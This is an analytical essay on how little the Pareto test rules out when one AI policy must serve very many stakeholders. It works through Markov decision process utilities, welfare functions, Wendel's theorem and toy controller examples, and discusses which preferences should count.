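# Choosing one AI policy for very many stakeholders when almost every policy is Pareto-optimal

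## Background: one AI policy for many stakeholders

Many AI systems act for more than one person. A controller that balances an electricity grid serves every household connected to it, and a chatbot's developer must choose one pattern of behaviour for a very large number of people. These people want different things, but the system can run only one policy. A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, that determines how an AI system acts in each situation. A stakeholder is a party whose interests the policy must serve, and *n* is the number of stakeholders.

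Economists have a minimum test for choices of this kind, named after Vilfredo Pareto. A policy fails if another available policy is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one. Few people object to the test, since nobody loses when a failing policy is replaced by the better one. But with thousands or millions of stakeholders, nearly every change of policy makes somebody worse off, so the test tends to rule out almost nothing.

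Better information about what people want will not remove their disagreement over how AI should behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) calls this disagreement a "fundamentally unsolvable problem", but adds that societies have accepted ways of living with it, such as voting. The previous year's *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) suggested combining social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, with multi-objective methods, which search for good compromises between several goals.

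### What safety verification leaves open

The problem appears in a fairly pure form in guaranteed safe AI, an approach that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit. The certificate may be a full proof or something weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification.

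For a self-driving car, the world model covers how the car, other vehicles and pedestrians move. The specification might contain the rules of lawful driving and a limit on the risk of injury. A driving policy may run only if the verifier can certify it. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide how much risk is acceptable through collective deliberation.

Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy a safety specification of this kind completely, leaving no pressure to keep optimizing after that. It therefore seems that more than one policy can often pass. Two driving policies might both keep the risk of injury under the limit, while one gets passengers home sooner and the other keeps traffic out of residential streets. The certificate gives no reason to prefer either, and the passengers and the residents will disagree about which is better, so verification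 can end with a set of permitted policies and a dispute about which to use.

For now, this picture fits controllers in well-understood environments better than it fits the most capable general-purpose models. Casper and colleagues report that methods for quantitative guarantees are not yet common or practical for frontier systems. But the same dispute arises without a proof, because a developer who relies on ordinary testing also ends up with several acceptable policies and has to pick one.

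### Policies and utilities

To compare policies, we need a number for how good each policy is for each stakeholder. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and *s* and *a* together determine the probability of each possible next state. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses a version with many stakeholders. They share the states, actions and probabilities, but each stakeholder *i* has a separate reward function *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), which is the value to *i* of taking action *a* in state *s*.

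A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its utility for stakeholder *i* is the long-run average reward that this stakeholder can expect from it:

*J*ᵢ(π) = lim (1/*T*) · E[ *R*ᵢ(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *R*ᵢ(*s*_T, *a*_T) ], as *T* grows without limit.

(A common alternative gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones.) A policy's occupancy measure *d*(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy visits state *s* and takes action *a* there. Every stakeholder's utility is linear in this measure, because *J*ᵢ(π) is the sum of *d*(*s*, *a*) · *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions.

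Even when the stakeholders' utilities are known, having each stakeholder rank all the policies and then applying a standard voting rule is impractical. Alamdari and colleagues point out that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. A system with only 50 states and two possible actions in each has 2⁵⁰ policies, more than a quadrillion, not counting randomized ones. Large AI models have a form of the same difficulty. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that the alternatives in this case are settings of a model's very many parameters, whereas classical social choice theory assumes a list of distinct options.

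### Dominance and the frontier

Policy π′ dominates policy π if *J*ᵢ(π′) ≥ *J*ᵢ(π) for every stakeholder *i*, with a strict inequality for at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no feasible policy dominates it. Each policy produces a list of *n* utilities, one per stakeholder, and the frontier is the set of these lists for all Pareto-optimal policies. With two stakeholders, one can draw the frontier as a curve, and moving along it raises one stakeholder's utility while lowering the other's.

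The Pareto test does catch real mistakes. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents and two decisions. The first decision gives the agents costs of 1 and 2, and the second gives each a cost of 3. The Gini index, a widely used measure of inequality, is 1/6 for the first decision and 0 for the second. An engineer minimizing the Gini index would therefore choose the second, which the Pareto test rejects because it is worse for both agents.

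What the test cannot do is choose between two points on the frontier.

### Three welfare functions and the disagreement point

Choosing between points on the frontier requires a criterion that weighs one stakeholder's loss against another's gain. The most common kind is a welfare function, a formula that turns all *n* utilities into one number to maximize. Hall and colleagues restate a theorem that supports this approach when there are at least three possible outcomes. It assumes that the social ranking places one outcome above another if it is strictly better for everyone, that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people fare under those two, and that small errors in the data cannot overturn the ranking. Under these assumptions, a single continuous function of the individual utilities reproduces the entire ranking, though the theorem does not determine which function to use.

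The three basic candidates are utilitarian welfare, which is the sum of the stakeholders' utilities; egalitarian welfare, which is the smallest of those utilities; and Nash welfare, which is a product and goes back to the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. The product requires a zero for each stakeholder, and the natural choice is the disagreement point, which is what each stakeholder gets if they reach no agreement. Nash welfare multiplies the gains over that point. Hall and colleagues call it a benchmark outcome and note that engineered systems usually have an obvious one, such as a fallback policy or no service at all. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point from the feasible utilities, given the disagreement point. The best known is to maximize the product of gains.

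In the paper's example, several households can together generate more solar power than the local grid can take, so the operator has to cut somebody's output. If a unit of electricity is worth the same to every household, the three welfare functions become three familiar rules.

| Welfare function | Quantity to maximize | What one must be able to compare across stakeholders | Rule for the solar households |
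|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of utilities | Sizes of gains and losses | Cut as little energy in total as possible |
| Nash | Product of gains over the disagreement point | Nothing, once that point is fixed | Maximize the product of the accepted outputs |
| Egalitarian | Smallest utility | Who is worse off than whom | Make the largest cut as small as possible |

The third column matters a good deal in practice because it depends on what the designer knows. Utilitarian welfare requires the most knowledge. Doubling one stakeholder's reward function doesn't change how that stakeholder ranks the policies, but it may change which policy has the highest sum across stakeholders. Alamdari and colleagues regard this as a serious defect, because anyone who infers people's rewards from their behaviour cannot tell the original function from the doubled one.

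The product avoids the problem, as the solar example shows. Suppose the disagreement point is that the grid accepts nothing. If the grid accepts *x*ᵢ units from household *i*, and a unit is worth θᵢ to that household, the household's gain is θᵢ*x*ᵢ. In the product of all the households' gains, the θ's form a single factor that is the same for every possible decision, so the operator can find the best decision without knowing any of them. However, the answer now depends on the disagreement point, so a household with a better fallback has a different claim.

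All three functions select Pareto-optimal policies, with small qualifications. A policy with the largest sum is always Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a larger sum. The same goes for the largest product, as long as everyone gains something. The egalitarian rule can produce ties, and one of the tied policies may dominate another, so the rule needs a tie-breaker.

### A funder's request for bargaining solutions

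The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency that pays for ambitious research, has funded work on this combination of verified safety and unresolved disagreement. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed, set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system with a world model and safety specifications that keeps other AI agents within safe limits. In October 2024, ARIA published *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals on "sociotechnical integration", with £3.4 million for two to six teams over up to 18 months.

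One of the five open problems the call gave as examples was "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases where stakeholders' goals, preferences and tolerance for risk cannot be reconciled. ARIA sketched two approaches. Researchers might merge different people's specifications, each of the form "reach these states and avoid those", into one score for everything the system does over time. Or they might use offline multi-objective reinforcement learning to explore the Pareto frontier and find, in a reasonable number of iterations, the policy that implements the bargaining solution. Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward; "offline" means that the system learns only from recorded data, and "multi-objective" means that the separate rewards are not combined into one. How well the second approach works with very many stakeholders depends on how large the frontier is.

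The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected and that the agency had stopped a funding round for specialized machine learning in favour of a broader toolkit for verification. In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before but keeps quantitative bargaining solutions on the list of open problems. ASPAI, a project on aggregating people's safety preferences, has also published results. One of its studies, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* by Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), examines which options a society should consent to before anyone picks one.

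### A controller with a million stakeholders

For example, suppose a controller can operate in three modes, A, B and C, and the verifier has certified every way of dividing its operation between them. The operator must choose the shares *a*, *b* and *c*, which are each at least 0 and add up to 1. Of the 1,000,000 stakeholders, 600,000 value only mode A, 300,000 only mode B, and 100,000 only mode C. Each stakeholder's utility is the share of the mode they value, so it is *a* for the first group, *b* for the second and *c* for the third. The disagreement point is that the system is off and everyone gets 0.

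This is a Markov decision process with one state and three actions. A policy is the list of probabilities (*a*, *b*, *c*), and the occupancy measure is that same list.

Every split is Pareto-optimal. If a split (*a*′, *b*′, *c*′) dominated (*a*, *b*, *c*), none of its three shares would be smaller and at least one would be larger, so *a*′ + *b*′ + *c*′ would exceed *a* + *b* + *c*. This is impossible because both sums equal 1.

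Running mode A all the time therefore passes the Pareto test, even though it leaves 400,000 people with exactly what they would have if the system were off. Running mode C all the time also passes, even though 900,000 people then get nothing. Moving one percentage point of time from C to B would help 300,000 stakeholders and hurt 100,000, so it is not a Pareto improvement. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the groups, and the result would be the same with three stakeholders, one for each mode, or with three billion. The test could rule out only policies that leave the controller idle. For example, if the controller ran A for 50% of the time, B for 30% and C for 10%, and sat idle for the rest, giving the idle 10% to A would help 600,000 people and harm no one.

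Because almost every policy is Pareto-optimal, an operator who wants to justify one split over another needs another criterion. The operator also needs to know whether one can compute a policy that meets this criterion without first building the Pareto frontier.

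## Measuring how much the Pareto test still rules out

In the three-mode controller, the Pareto test could reject only policies that leave the system idle. That example is extreme. Two calculations that need very little data give an operator a first estimate of how close a real system comes to it. One applies to a finite list of candidate policies, and the other to all the randomized policies that the system could run.

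### A finite list of candidates

Suppose a developer has trained *K* versions of a chatbot and wants to discard the ones that fail the Pareto test. The number left depends on how the stakeholders' opinions relate to one another. The simplest assumption is that all the utilities are independent random numbers without ties. Every ranking of the versions is then equally likely, and one stakeholder's ranking carries no information about another's.

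Take one candidate, and let *u*ᵢ be the probability that a random rival is better for stakeholder *i*. Before anyone looks at the candidate, *u*ᵢ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A rival dominates the candidate with probability *V* = *u*₁ · *u*₂ · … · *u*ₙ, so the candidate survives all *K* − 1 rivals with probability (1 − *V*)ᴷ⁻¹. The average of *V*ʲ is 1/(*j* + 1)ⁿ. Expanding the power, averaging each term and multiplying by the number of candidates gives the expected number of Pareto-optimal ones:

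*E*(*K*, *n*) = Σ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · C(*K*, *k*) / *k*ⁿ⁻¹, summed over *k* = 1, …, *K*,

where C(*K*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* candidates out of *K*.

The formula is exact, but a computer handles it badly. With 100 candidates and two stakeholders, the middle terms are larger than 10²⁷, while the answer is about 5.2, so rounding errors swamp the result. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, ran into this problem and used a recurrence instead. Sort the candidates by the last stakeholder's preferences. Only the candidates above the *k*-th one can dominate it, so it is Pareto-optimal if none of them beats it for all the other stakeholders. This has probability *E*(*k*, *n* − 1)/*k*, and therefore

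*E*(*K*, *n*) = *E*(1, *n* − 1)/1 + *E*(2, *n* − 1)/2 + … + *E*(*K*, *n* − 1)/*K*, with *E*(*K*, 1) = 1.

| Stakeholders | Expected Pareto-optimal candidates out of 10 | Out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.93 | 14 |
| 3 | 5.06 | 104 |
| 5 | 8.13 | about 1,900 |
| 10 | 9.92 | about 103,000 |
| 20 | 9.9999 | about 895,000 |
| 40 | 10, to nine decimal places | all but about one |

The Pareto test cuts a million candidate policies to about 14 when there are two stakeholders, but with 20 stakeholders it keeps almost nine-tenths of the million.

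Bentley, Kung and colleagues studied counts like these in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors and applications* (1978). In *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games* (1981), O'Neill studied them for bargaining games in which *n* players must agree on one of several outcomes and all preference rankings are equally likely. According to *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*, O'Neill worked out the whole distribution of the number of Pareto-optimal outcomes.

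Counting the expected number of dominated pairs gives a quick estimate without a sum. One policy beats another for a given stakeholder with probability 1/2, so it dominates the other with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A list of *K* candidates contains *K*(*K* − 1) ordered pairs, so the expected number in which the first policy dominates the second is *K*(*K* − 1)/2ⁿ. With a million candidates and 60 stakeholders, this is about 0.0000009, or less than one in a million, so the developer could skip the test.

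*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives the same bound, showing that the last dominated candidates disappear at about 2.885 · ln *K* stakeholders, or twice the base-2 logarithm of *K*. For a million candidates, that is 40 stakeholders. Near this point, the number of dominated candidates approximately follows a Poisson distribution. With 40 stakeholders its mean is 0.91, so there is roughly a 40% chance that the test rejects none of the million candidates. A typical candidate becomes likely to pass the test with far fewer stakeholders. Jacobovic and Zuk show that its chance of passing switches from near 0 to near 1 at around ln *K* stakeholders, and for a million candidates it crosses one half between 14 and 15.

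Coarse ratings delay the switch. Suppose stakeholders only approve or disapprove of each candidate, and approve with probability *p*. Jacobovic and Zuk find that the threshold moves from ln *K* to ln *K* divided by −*p* · ln *p*. For a million candidates, the threshold is about 40 stakeholders if *p* is 0.5 and nearly 1,400 if *p* is 0.99. (In the theorem, a candidate counts as beaten even if a rival only ties with it for everyone. The numerical results suggest that the ordinary test behaves similarly.) Even 1,400 is far fewer than a million stakeholders. If a million stakeholders had strict and independent preferences, the list would need about 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ candidates before we could expect a single dominated pair.

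### All randomized policies

An operator who can randomize has infinitely many policies to choose from, so counting them no longer works. Alamdari and colleagues describe the possible occupancy measures as forming a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. The frequencies in an occupancy measure cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it.

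Let *D* be the number of independent ways to change a policy's behaviour. With *S* states and *A* actions in each, there are *S* · *A* frequencies and *S* independent equations, so *D* = *S*(*A* − 1). This assumes that every policy settles into a single recurring set of states and that each state belongs to that set under some policy. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) also makes the first assumption throughout. The three-mode controller has one state and three actions, so *D* = 2, because the shares of modes A and B determine the share of C.

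An interior policy is one that gives every action some probability in every state, so the operator can change it slightly in any direction. Because utilities are linear in the occupancy measure, a change that helps a stakeholder at one interior policy helps that stakeholder at all of them. Another policy therefore dominates an interior policy exactly when some direction of change hurts nobody and helps somebody.

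One can picture each stakeholder's reward function as an arrow in *D*-dimensional space, pointing in the direction of change that this stakeholder likes best. A stakeholder opposes every direction that makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the arrow. A direction that nobody opposes exists only if all the arrows lie in one half-space, that is, on one side of some flat surface through the origin. (Arrows on the surface itself belong to indifferent stakeholders, and at least one arrow must lie off it.)

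It follows that if the test rejects any policy, it rejects every interior policy. Suppose policy Y dominates policy X, where both can be anywhere in the polytope. The change from X to Y hurts nobody and helps somebody, and a small enough version of that change is possible from any interior policy, so every interior policy is dominated too. A policy drawn at random from the polytope is interior with probability 1, so the share of policies that the test rejects is either 100% or zero.

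In linear programming, which optimizes linear quantities under linear constraints, the case where the Pareto test rules out nothing is called complete efficiency. Benveniste (1977), in *Testing for complete efficiency in a vector maximization problem*, looked for ways to detect it. *Complete efficiency and the initialization of algorithms for multiple objective programming* (1991) suggests that it "may be more common than has been thought", especially when the feasible region has no interior. The set of occupancy measures has no interior, because the equations they must satisfy confine them to a lower-dimensional slice of the space of all frequencies.

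The theory applies because a many-stakeholder decision process is a linear program with many objectives. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, prove this equivalence for processes that end after a fixed number of steps. They also show that a policy is efficient if and only if it maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives with all weights positive. An interior policy can maximize a weighted sum only if the sum is the same for all policies. Complete efficiency therefore means that, under some positive weights, the stakeholders are playing a zero-sum game. In the controller, these weights can be 1/600,000 for each person who values A, 1/300,000 for each who values B, and 1/100,000 for each who values C. The weighted total is then *a* + *b* + *c*, which is always 1.

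Luo and Pappas prove that the frontier lies on the boundary of the polytope of achievable utility vectors. This excludes a great deal when there are few stakeholders. But once *n* is larger than *D*, the achievable vectors form a flat object in a larger space, like a sheet of paper in a room, so all of them are on the boundary and the result excludes none.

### The odds for random preferences

Checking whether the arrows fit into one half-space requires the reward functions. If preferences are symmetric in a particular sense, a theorem Wendel published in 1962 gives the probability that the arrows fit before the reward functions are known. The controller example illustrates the proof, using a sign-flipping argument close to the one in *From bocce to positivity* (2014).

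With *D* = 2, the arrows lie in a plane. For each stakeholder, the line through the origin at right angles to their arrow separates the directions they support from those they oppose. These *n* lines cut the plane into 2*n* sectors, and all directions within a sector have the same supporters and opponents. Only 2*n* of the 2ⁿ conceivable patterns of support and opposition therefore occur. If each stakeholder is as likely to have the opposite preferences as the actual ones, unanimous support is as likely as any other pattern to be among them, so its probability of occurring is 2*n*/2ⁿ. This is 1/2 for four stakeholders and about 0.00004 for 20.

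In *D* dimensions one has to count the regions that *n* flat surfaces through the origin create, and the probability that all the arrows fit into one half-space becomes

*P* = [C(*n* − 1, 0) + C(*n* − 1, 1) + … + C(*n* − 1, *D* − 1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

As *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) points out, this is the probability of getting at most *D* − 1 heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At *n* = 2*D* it is exactly 1/2. For *D* = 10 and *n* = 40 it is about 0.0005, the chance of at most 9 heads in 39 tosses. For larger *n*, even a policy picked at random is almost certain to be efficient.

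In a system with 50 states and two actions in each, *D* is only 50. With 100 random stakeholders, there is an even chance that no policy dominates any other. With 200, the chance that the test rejects any policy is less than one in a billion. This result is stronger than the one for lists, because when the arrows don't fit into a half-space, no list of policies, however long, can contain a dominated pair.

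Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, give a new proof of the theorem and state its two conditions. Reversing any stakeholder's arrow must leave the joint probabilities unchanged, and any *D* of the arrows must almost surely be linearly independent. The arrows can still be statistically dependent, for example through their lengths. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that the formula's error is exponentially small even for some discrete distributions where linearly dependent arrows are common.

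When many people have identical preferences, *n* should count only distinct reward functions, because duplicate arrows don't affect whether all the arrows fit into a half-plane. The controller's million stakeholders have only three distinct arrows. Three random arrows in a plane would fit into a half-plane with probability 3/4, but these three don't because they point away from one another.

### What correlated preferences change

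Real preferences are correlated, so both calculations need some correction. For a list of candidates, correlation can greatly slow the decline in the chance of unanimity. Suppose that when *n* stakeholders compare two policies, every tally from 0 to *n* in favour of the first is equally likely. A unanimous vote for the first policy then has probability 1/(*n* + 1). For a million stakeholders that is about one in a million, far larger than 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023) reports that in elections simulated under a model of this type, pairs of options on which all voters agree still became rarer as the number of voters grew.

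For randomized policies, the effect depends on the kind of correlation. If people differ in only a few ways, the Pareto test rules out even less.

A chatbot that can treat every user and every topic differently may have a *D* far larger than the number of stakeholders. If *D* is at least the number of stakeholders and the arrows are linearly independent, some change helps everyone, so the test rejects every interior policy. Intuitively, the developer can improve a different part of the chatbot's behaviour for each person.

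Suppose people's preferences differ only in a few factors, such as how cautious, brief and blunt they want the answers to be. With *r* factors, the arrows lie in an *r*-dimensional space, and *r* replaces *D* in Wendel's formula. If opposite tastes are also equally likely, there is an even chance that every policy is efficient with only 2*r* people. For five factors this means ten people, and with 40 people the chance that the test rejects any policy is about one in six million. Modeling preferences with few factors may save computation, but it leaves fewer directions in which a policy could change without anyone objecting.

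Wendel's theorem assumes a symmetry that real preferences lack, since nobody is as likely to want a blackout as to want to avoid one. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) cites a result by Wagner and Welzl that, among independent arrows from one continuous distribution, the probability of not fitting into a half-space is highest in the symmetric case. Wendel's number is therefore the worst case for the Pareto test, and any lean towards a shared direction can only raise the chance that the test rules out a policy.

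To see what the Pareto test rules out when stakeholders agree, suppose that each of the controller's modes has a safe and a risky version. Both provide the same service, but the risky one may black out the grid, which lowers every stakeholder's expected utility by 0.2 per unit of time it is used. A person who values A then has utility *a* − 0.2*u*, where *u* is the share of time the controller spends in risky versions. Replacing a risky version with the safe version of the same mode helps all million people, so the test rejects every policy that ever uses a risky version, which is nearly all policies. It rejects none of the rest, which are the original splits between A, B and C.

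Stakeholders can agree that an outcome is bad and still disagree about whether to avoid it. Suppose the safe versions provide only 70% as much service. When the operator replaces a unit of risky A with safe A, someone who values A loses 0.3 and gains 0.2, so they oppose the switch. The others gain 0.2 each, and the operator can compensate the person who values A by also moving a little time from safe B and safe C to safe A. The combined change leaves everyone better off, so the test still rejects the interior policies. If the safe versions provided less than 40% as much service, similar changes towards the risky versions would leave everyone better off, and the test would reject mixtures of safe and risky versions in favour of riskier ones.

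The agreement also has to be unanimous. Suppose each stakeholder independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opposing a change. Out of a million stakeholders, about ten will oppose it, and the probability that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000.

### Looking for a change that nobody opposes

Since the answer depends so much on the actual preferences, an operator who has estimates of the reward functions should check them directly. This takes one linear program. Start from a policy π that takes every action with equal probability in each state, and look for the policy π′ that solves

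maximize Σᵢ [*J*ᵢ(π′) − *J*ᵢ(π)], subject to *J*ᵢ(π′) ≥ *J*ᵢ(π) for every stakeholder *i*.

The unknowns are the frequencies in the occupancy measure of π′, which must also satisfy the polytope's constraints. The objective and constraints are all linear, so standard software can solve the problem, although a million stakeholders add a million constraints unless many of them have identical reward functions.

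If the maximum is zero, no policy dominates π and, because π is interior, no policy dominates any other. The operator can then stop using the Pareto test for this problem. If the maximum is positive, nobody opposes moving from π to π′, and the test rejects every interior policy.

A sample of stakeholders may be enough to show that no Pareto improvement exists. If every change that helps one member of the sample hurts another, and no change leaves the whole sample indifferent, then every change hurts someone in the sample, and adding the remaining stakeholders cannot alter that. By Wendel's formula, a sample of a few times *D* people with distinct and roughly symmetric preferences will usually be enough to show this. Finding a Pareto improvement for the sample proves little, because someone outside it may object.

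A single wrongly estimated reward can make the test reject a change that everybody would welcome, so it is sensible to solve the program again while allowing each stakeholder a loss no larger than the likely error. If the total gain then rises from zero to a large value, the finding that no policy dominates another may be due to estimation error.

When the maximum is positive, the solution also shows how much the Pareto test leaves undecided. The policy π′ is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would satisfy the same constraints with a larger total. By the same scaling argument as for interior policies, every policy that, in each state, uses only actions that π′ uses there is also Pareto-optimal.

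For the controller with safe and risky versions of equal quality, equal shares of all six options give each stakeholder a utility of 1/3 − 0.1, or about 0.233. The program's solution drops the risky versions and runs safe A 53.3% of the time and safe B and safe C 23.3% each. The people who value A get all of the gain because they are the largest group and the program maximizes a sum. People who value B or C stay at about 0.233. Since the solution uses all three safe modes, every other split between them is Pareto-optimal too.

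## Deciding how much weight Pareto efficiency deserves

Suppose the linear program finds that no policy for the controller dominates any other. The operator can then truthfully say that the chosen split is Pareto-optimal. Whether this should persuade anyone depends on why people want efficiency.

### Why people want efficiency, and what it leaves out

The argument for Pareto efficiency is that if a change helps somebody and harms no one, nobody has a reason to block it, and refusing it wastes the benefit. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* quotes an encyclopedia entry by Sean Ingham, who writes that economists typically regard Pareto-optimality as an indisputable condition for good laws and policies, although few would claim that it is enough.

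Amartya Sen has long objected that the Pareto criterion "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues" (Sen, 1999), which nobody can discuss without considering conflicts of interest. His Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, explains how economists came to rely on the criterion so heavily. Welfare economists used to be mostly utilitarians, who added up people's utilities. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them that comparing one person's utility with another's had no scientific basis. From the 1940s, economists therefore fell back on the Pareto criterion, which needs no such comparisons.

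A Pareto-efficient outcome can therefore be ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for all the others. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, although they propose Pareto efficiency as one of several tests for AI systems. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, makes the same point about two nations that share an AI system. A policy that maximizes the first nation's utility and ignores the second's is Pareto-optimal, but one would hardly expect both nations to agree to it. Crooked Timber's *The most misleading definition in economics* (2015) calls "Pareto optimal" arguably the most misleading term in economics.

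### When almost every policy passes

With a few dozen stakeholders and independent preferences, nearly every candidate policy is Pareto-optimal. A developer who reports that the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal therefore says little about how it differs from the other candidates, because almost any of them could have been described the same way.

Markey-Towler (2017), in *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory*, goes further, arguing that every state of society is Pareto-optimal in all real, non-extreme situations. If so, an economist who recommends any change also takes a political position on who should lose. The general claim seems too strong, because people do sometimes agree. For example, when the risky versions of the controller's modes had no benefit to offset the blackouts, the test rejected nearly all policies. But the argument holds for any problem in which the linear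 program finds no improvement.

The usual reply is that efficiency remains a necessary condition, and that meeting it takes no extra work. A policy that maximizes the sum of utilities is always Pareto-optimal, and so is a policy that maximizes any other welfare function *W* that rises whenever one stakeholder's utility rises and nobody else's falls. An operator who has chosen such a function therefore doesn't need to search separately for efficient policies. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) describe the Pareto ranking as the comparisons on which all such functions agree.

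Even a computation that stops early loses little utility to Pareto inefficiency. If the sum of utilities is within 100 of its maximum, a dominating policy can raise the total by at most 100, an average of 0.0001 per person for a million stakeholders.

I find this reply convincing as a defence of the condition, but it gives the operator no reason to choose one *W* over another.

 

In the controller, the utilitarian sum is highest when mode A runs all the time, while the Nash product, with utilities measured relative to the system being off, is highest at 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. Both policies are Pareto-efficient, so choosing between them requires another criterion. That may be a stronger standard such as the core, which lets groups object as well as the whole population.

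The test can still catch errors. Bachmann and colleagues suggest measuring how often a system violates a condition instead of demanding perfect compliance. In one version, the developer compares the system's output with what it would have produced without stakeholder input. If the output without input is better for somebody and worse for nobody, something has gone wrong. This check is useful with ten stakeholders, but with a million it will rarely detect a problem, because the system's actual output passes if even one person prefers it.

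### Hostile preferences and the single dissenter

If one stakeholder strictly prefers a policy to every alternative, that policy is Pareto-optimal, whatever everyone else thinks of it.

In the controller with safe and risky versions of equal quality, switching to a safe version helped all million people. Adding one person who profits from blackouts, and whose utility is the share of time the controller spends in risky versions, makes every policy that keeps the controller busy efficient. Reducing the risky share would hurt this person. Increasing it would hurt at least one of the original groups, because they would need more of A, B and C at once to make up for the extra blackouts, and the three shares already add up to 1. Changing the split between A, B and C while keeping the risky share fixed also hurts one of the original groups.

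Preferences about what happens to other people cause a worse problem. In one example, there are nine heretics and one fanatic, and an AI system can hand out 20 cakes and inflict any amount of torture. Each heretic's utility is the number of cakes they receive minus the torture they suffer. The fanatic's utility is the number of cakes they receive, plus the heretics' torture, minus the heretics' cakes. Giving the fanatic all 20 cakes and torturing the heretics is Pareto-optimal at every level of torture, because any relief for a heretic makes the fanatic worse off and there are no cakes left to compensate the fanatic.

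Compared with no cake and no torture, some changes benefit everyone. If the fanatic gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets one, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1. But the nine heretics together can get at most 10 of the 20 cakes without making the fanatic worse off. If each cake they got bothered the fanatic three times as much, the limit would be five. Requiring that nobody lose therefore rewards people for disliking others.

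Some people won't give up a conviction in exchange for any benefit. Suppose Bob thinks that a powerful AI system has a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have no such system than one that fails in this duty. Dave is a heretic who would rather have no system than be punished. Every policy for the system leaves Bob or Dave worse off than having no system, so no policy improves on that default for everyone. Bob might change his mind after learning more or thinking longer. But in a population of billions, one person like Bob who doesn't change his mind and one person like Dave are enough to rule out a policy that benefits everyone.

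The natural response is to exclude some preferences, which economists often do by assuming that people care only about the goods they receive themselves. Markey-Towler points out that under this assumption, if more goods are always better, making one person richer without limit while everyone else's goods stay the same is a series of Pareto improvements. The assumption excludes hatred and envy, but it also excludes the concern for fairness that might lead people to object.

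Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argued that counting every preference also has a drawback, because it can conflict with individual freedom. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses Sen's example of the right to read a book that others disapprove of. Suppose a prude most wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let a libertine enjoy it. The libertine would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. If each decides what to read, the libertine reads the book and the prude does not, although both would prefer the reverse. Anyone who thinks these free choices should stand has to give up efficiency even as a necessary condition, at least where preferences about other people's lives count.

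Somebody then has to decide which preferences to exclude. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) discuss correcting people's feedback for psychological biases, and ask whether someone could abuse that similar power to remove inconvenient views. Bachmann and colleagues want the weight of each stakeholder group to be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advice. The same procedure could also settle which preferences count. It would probably be easier to defend if the council published its rule before anyone knew whose preferences the rule would remove.

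### When the default is already efficient

An operator may want to promise that nobody will end up worse off than under some default. With many stakeholders, this promise can rule out every change. If preferences are independent and evenly divided, the probability that a given change suits all *n* stakeholders is only 2⁻ⁿ.

Suppose the controller already runs A for 50% of the time, B for 40% and C for 10%, and the operator takes this split as the disagreement point. A bargaining solution considers only policies that leave nobody below that point, so *a* must be at least 0.5, *b* at least 0.4 and *c* at least 0.1. These minimums already add up to 1, and the only split that meets them is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Maximizing the product of gains returns the default, and so does maximizing the smallest gain. (Nash's theory assumes that some policy makes everyone strictly better off, so strictly speaking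 it does not apply here.)

With other defaults, the same method gives other answers:

| Default split (A, B, C) | Idle time under the default | Split with the largest product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 100% | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| (0.45, 0.36, 0.09) | 10% | (0.51, 0.39, 0.10) |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | None | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |

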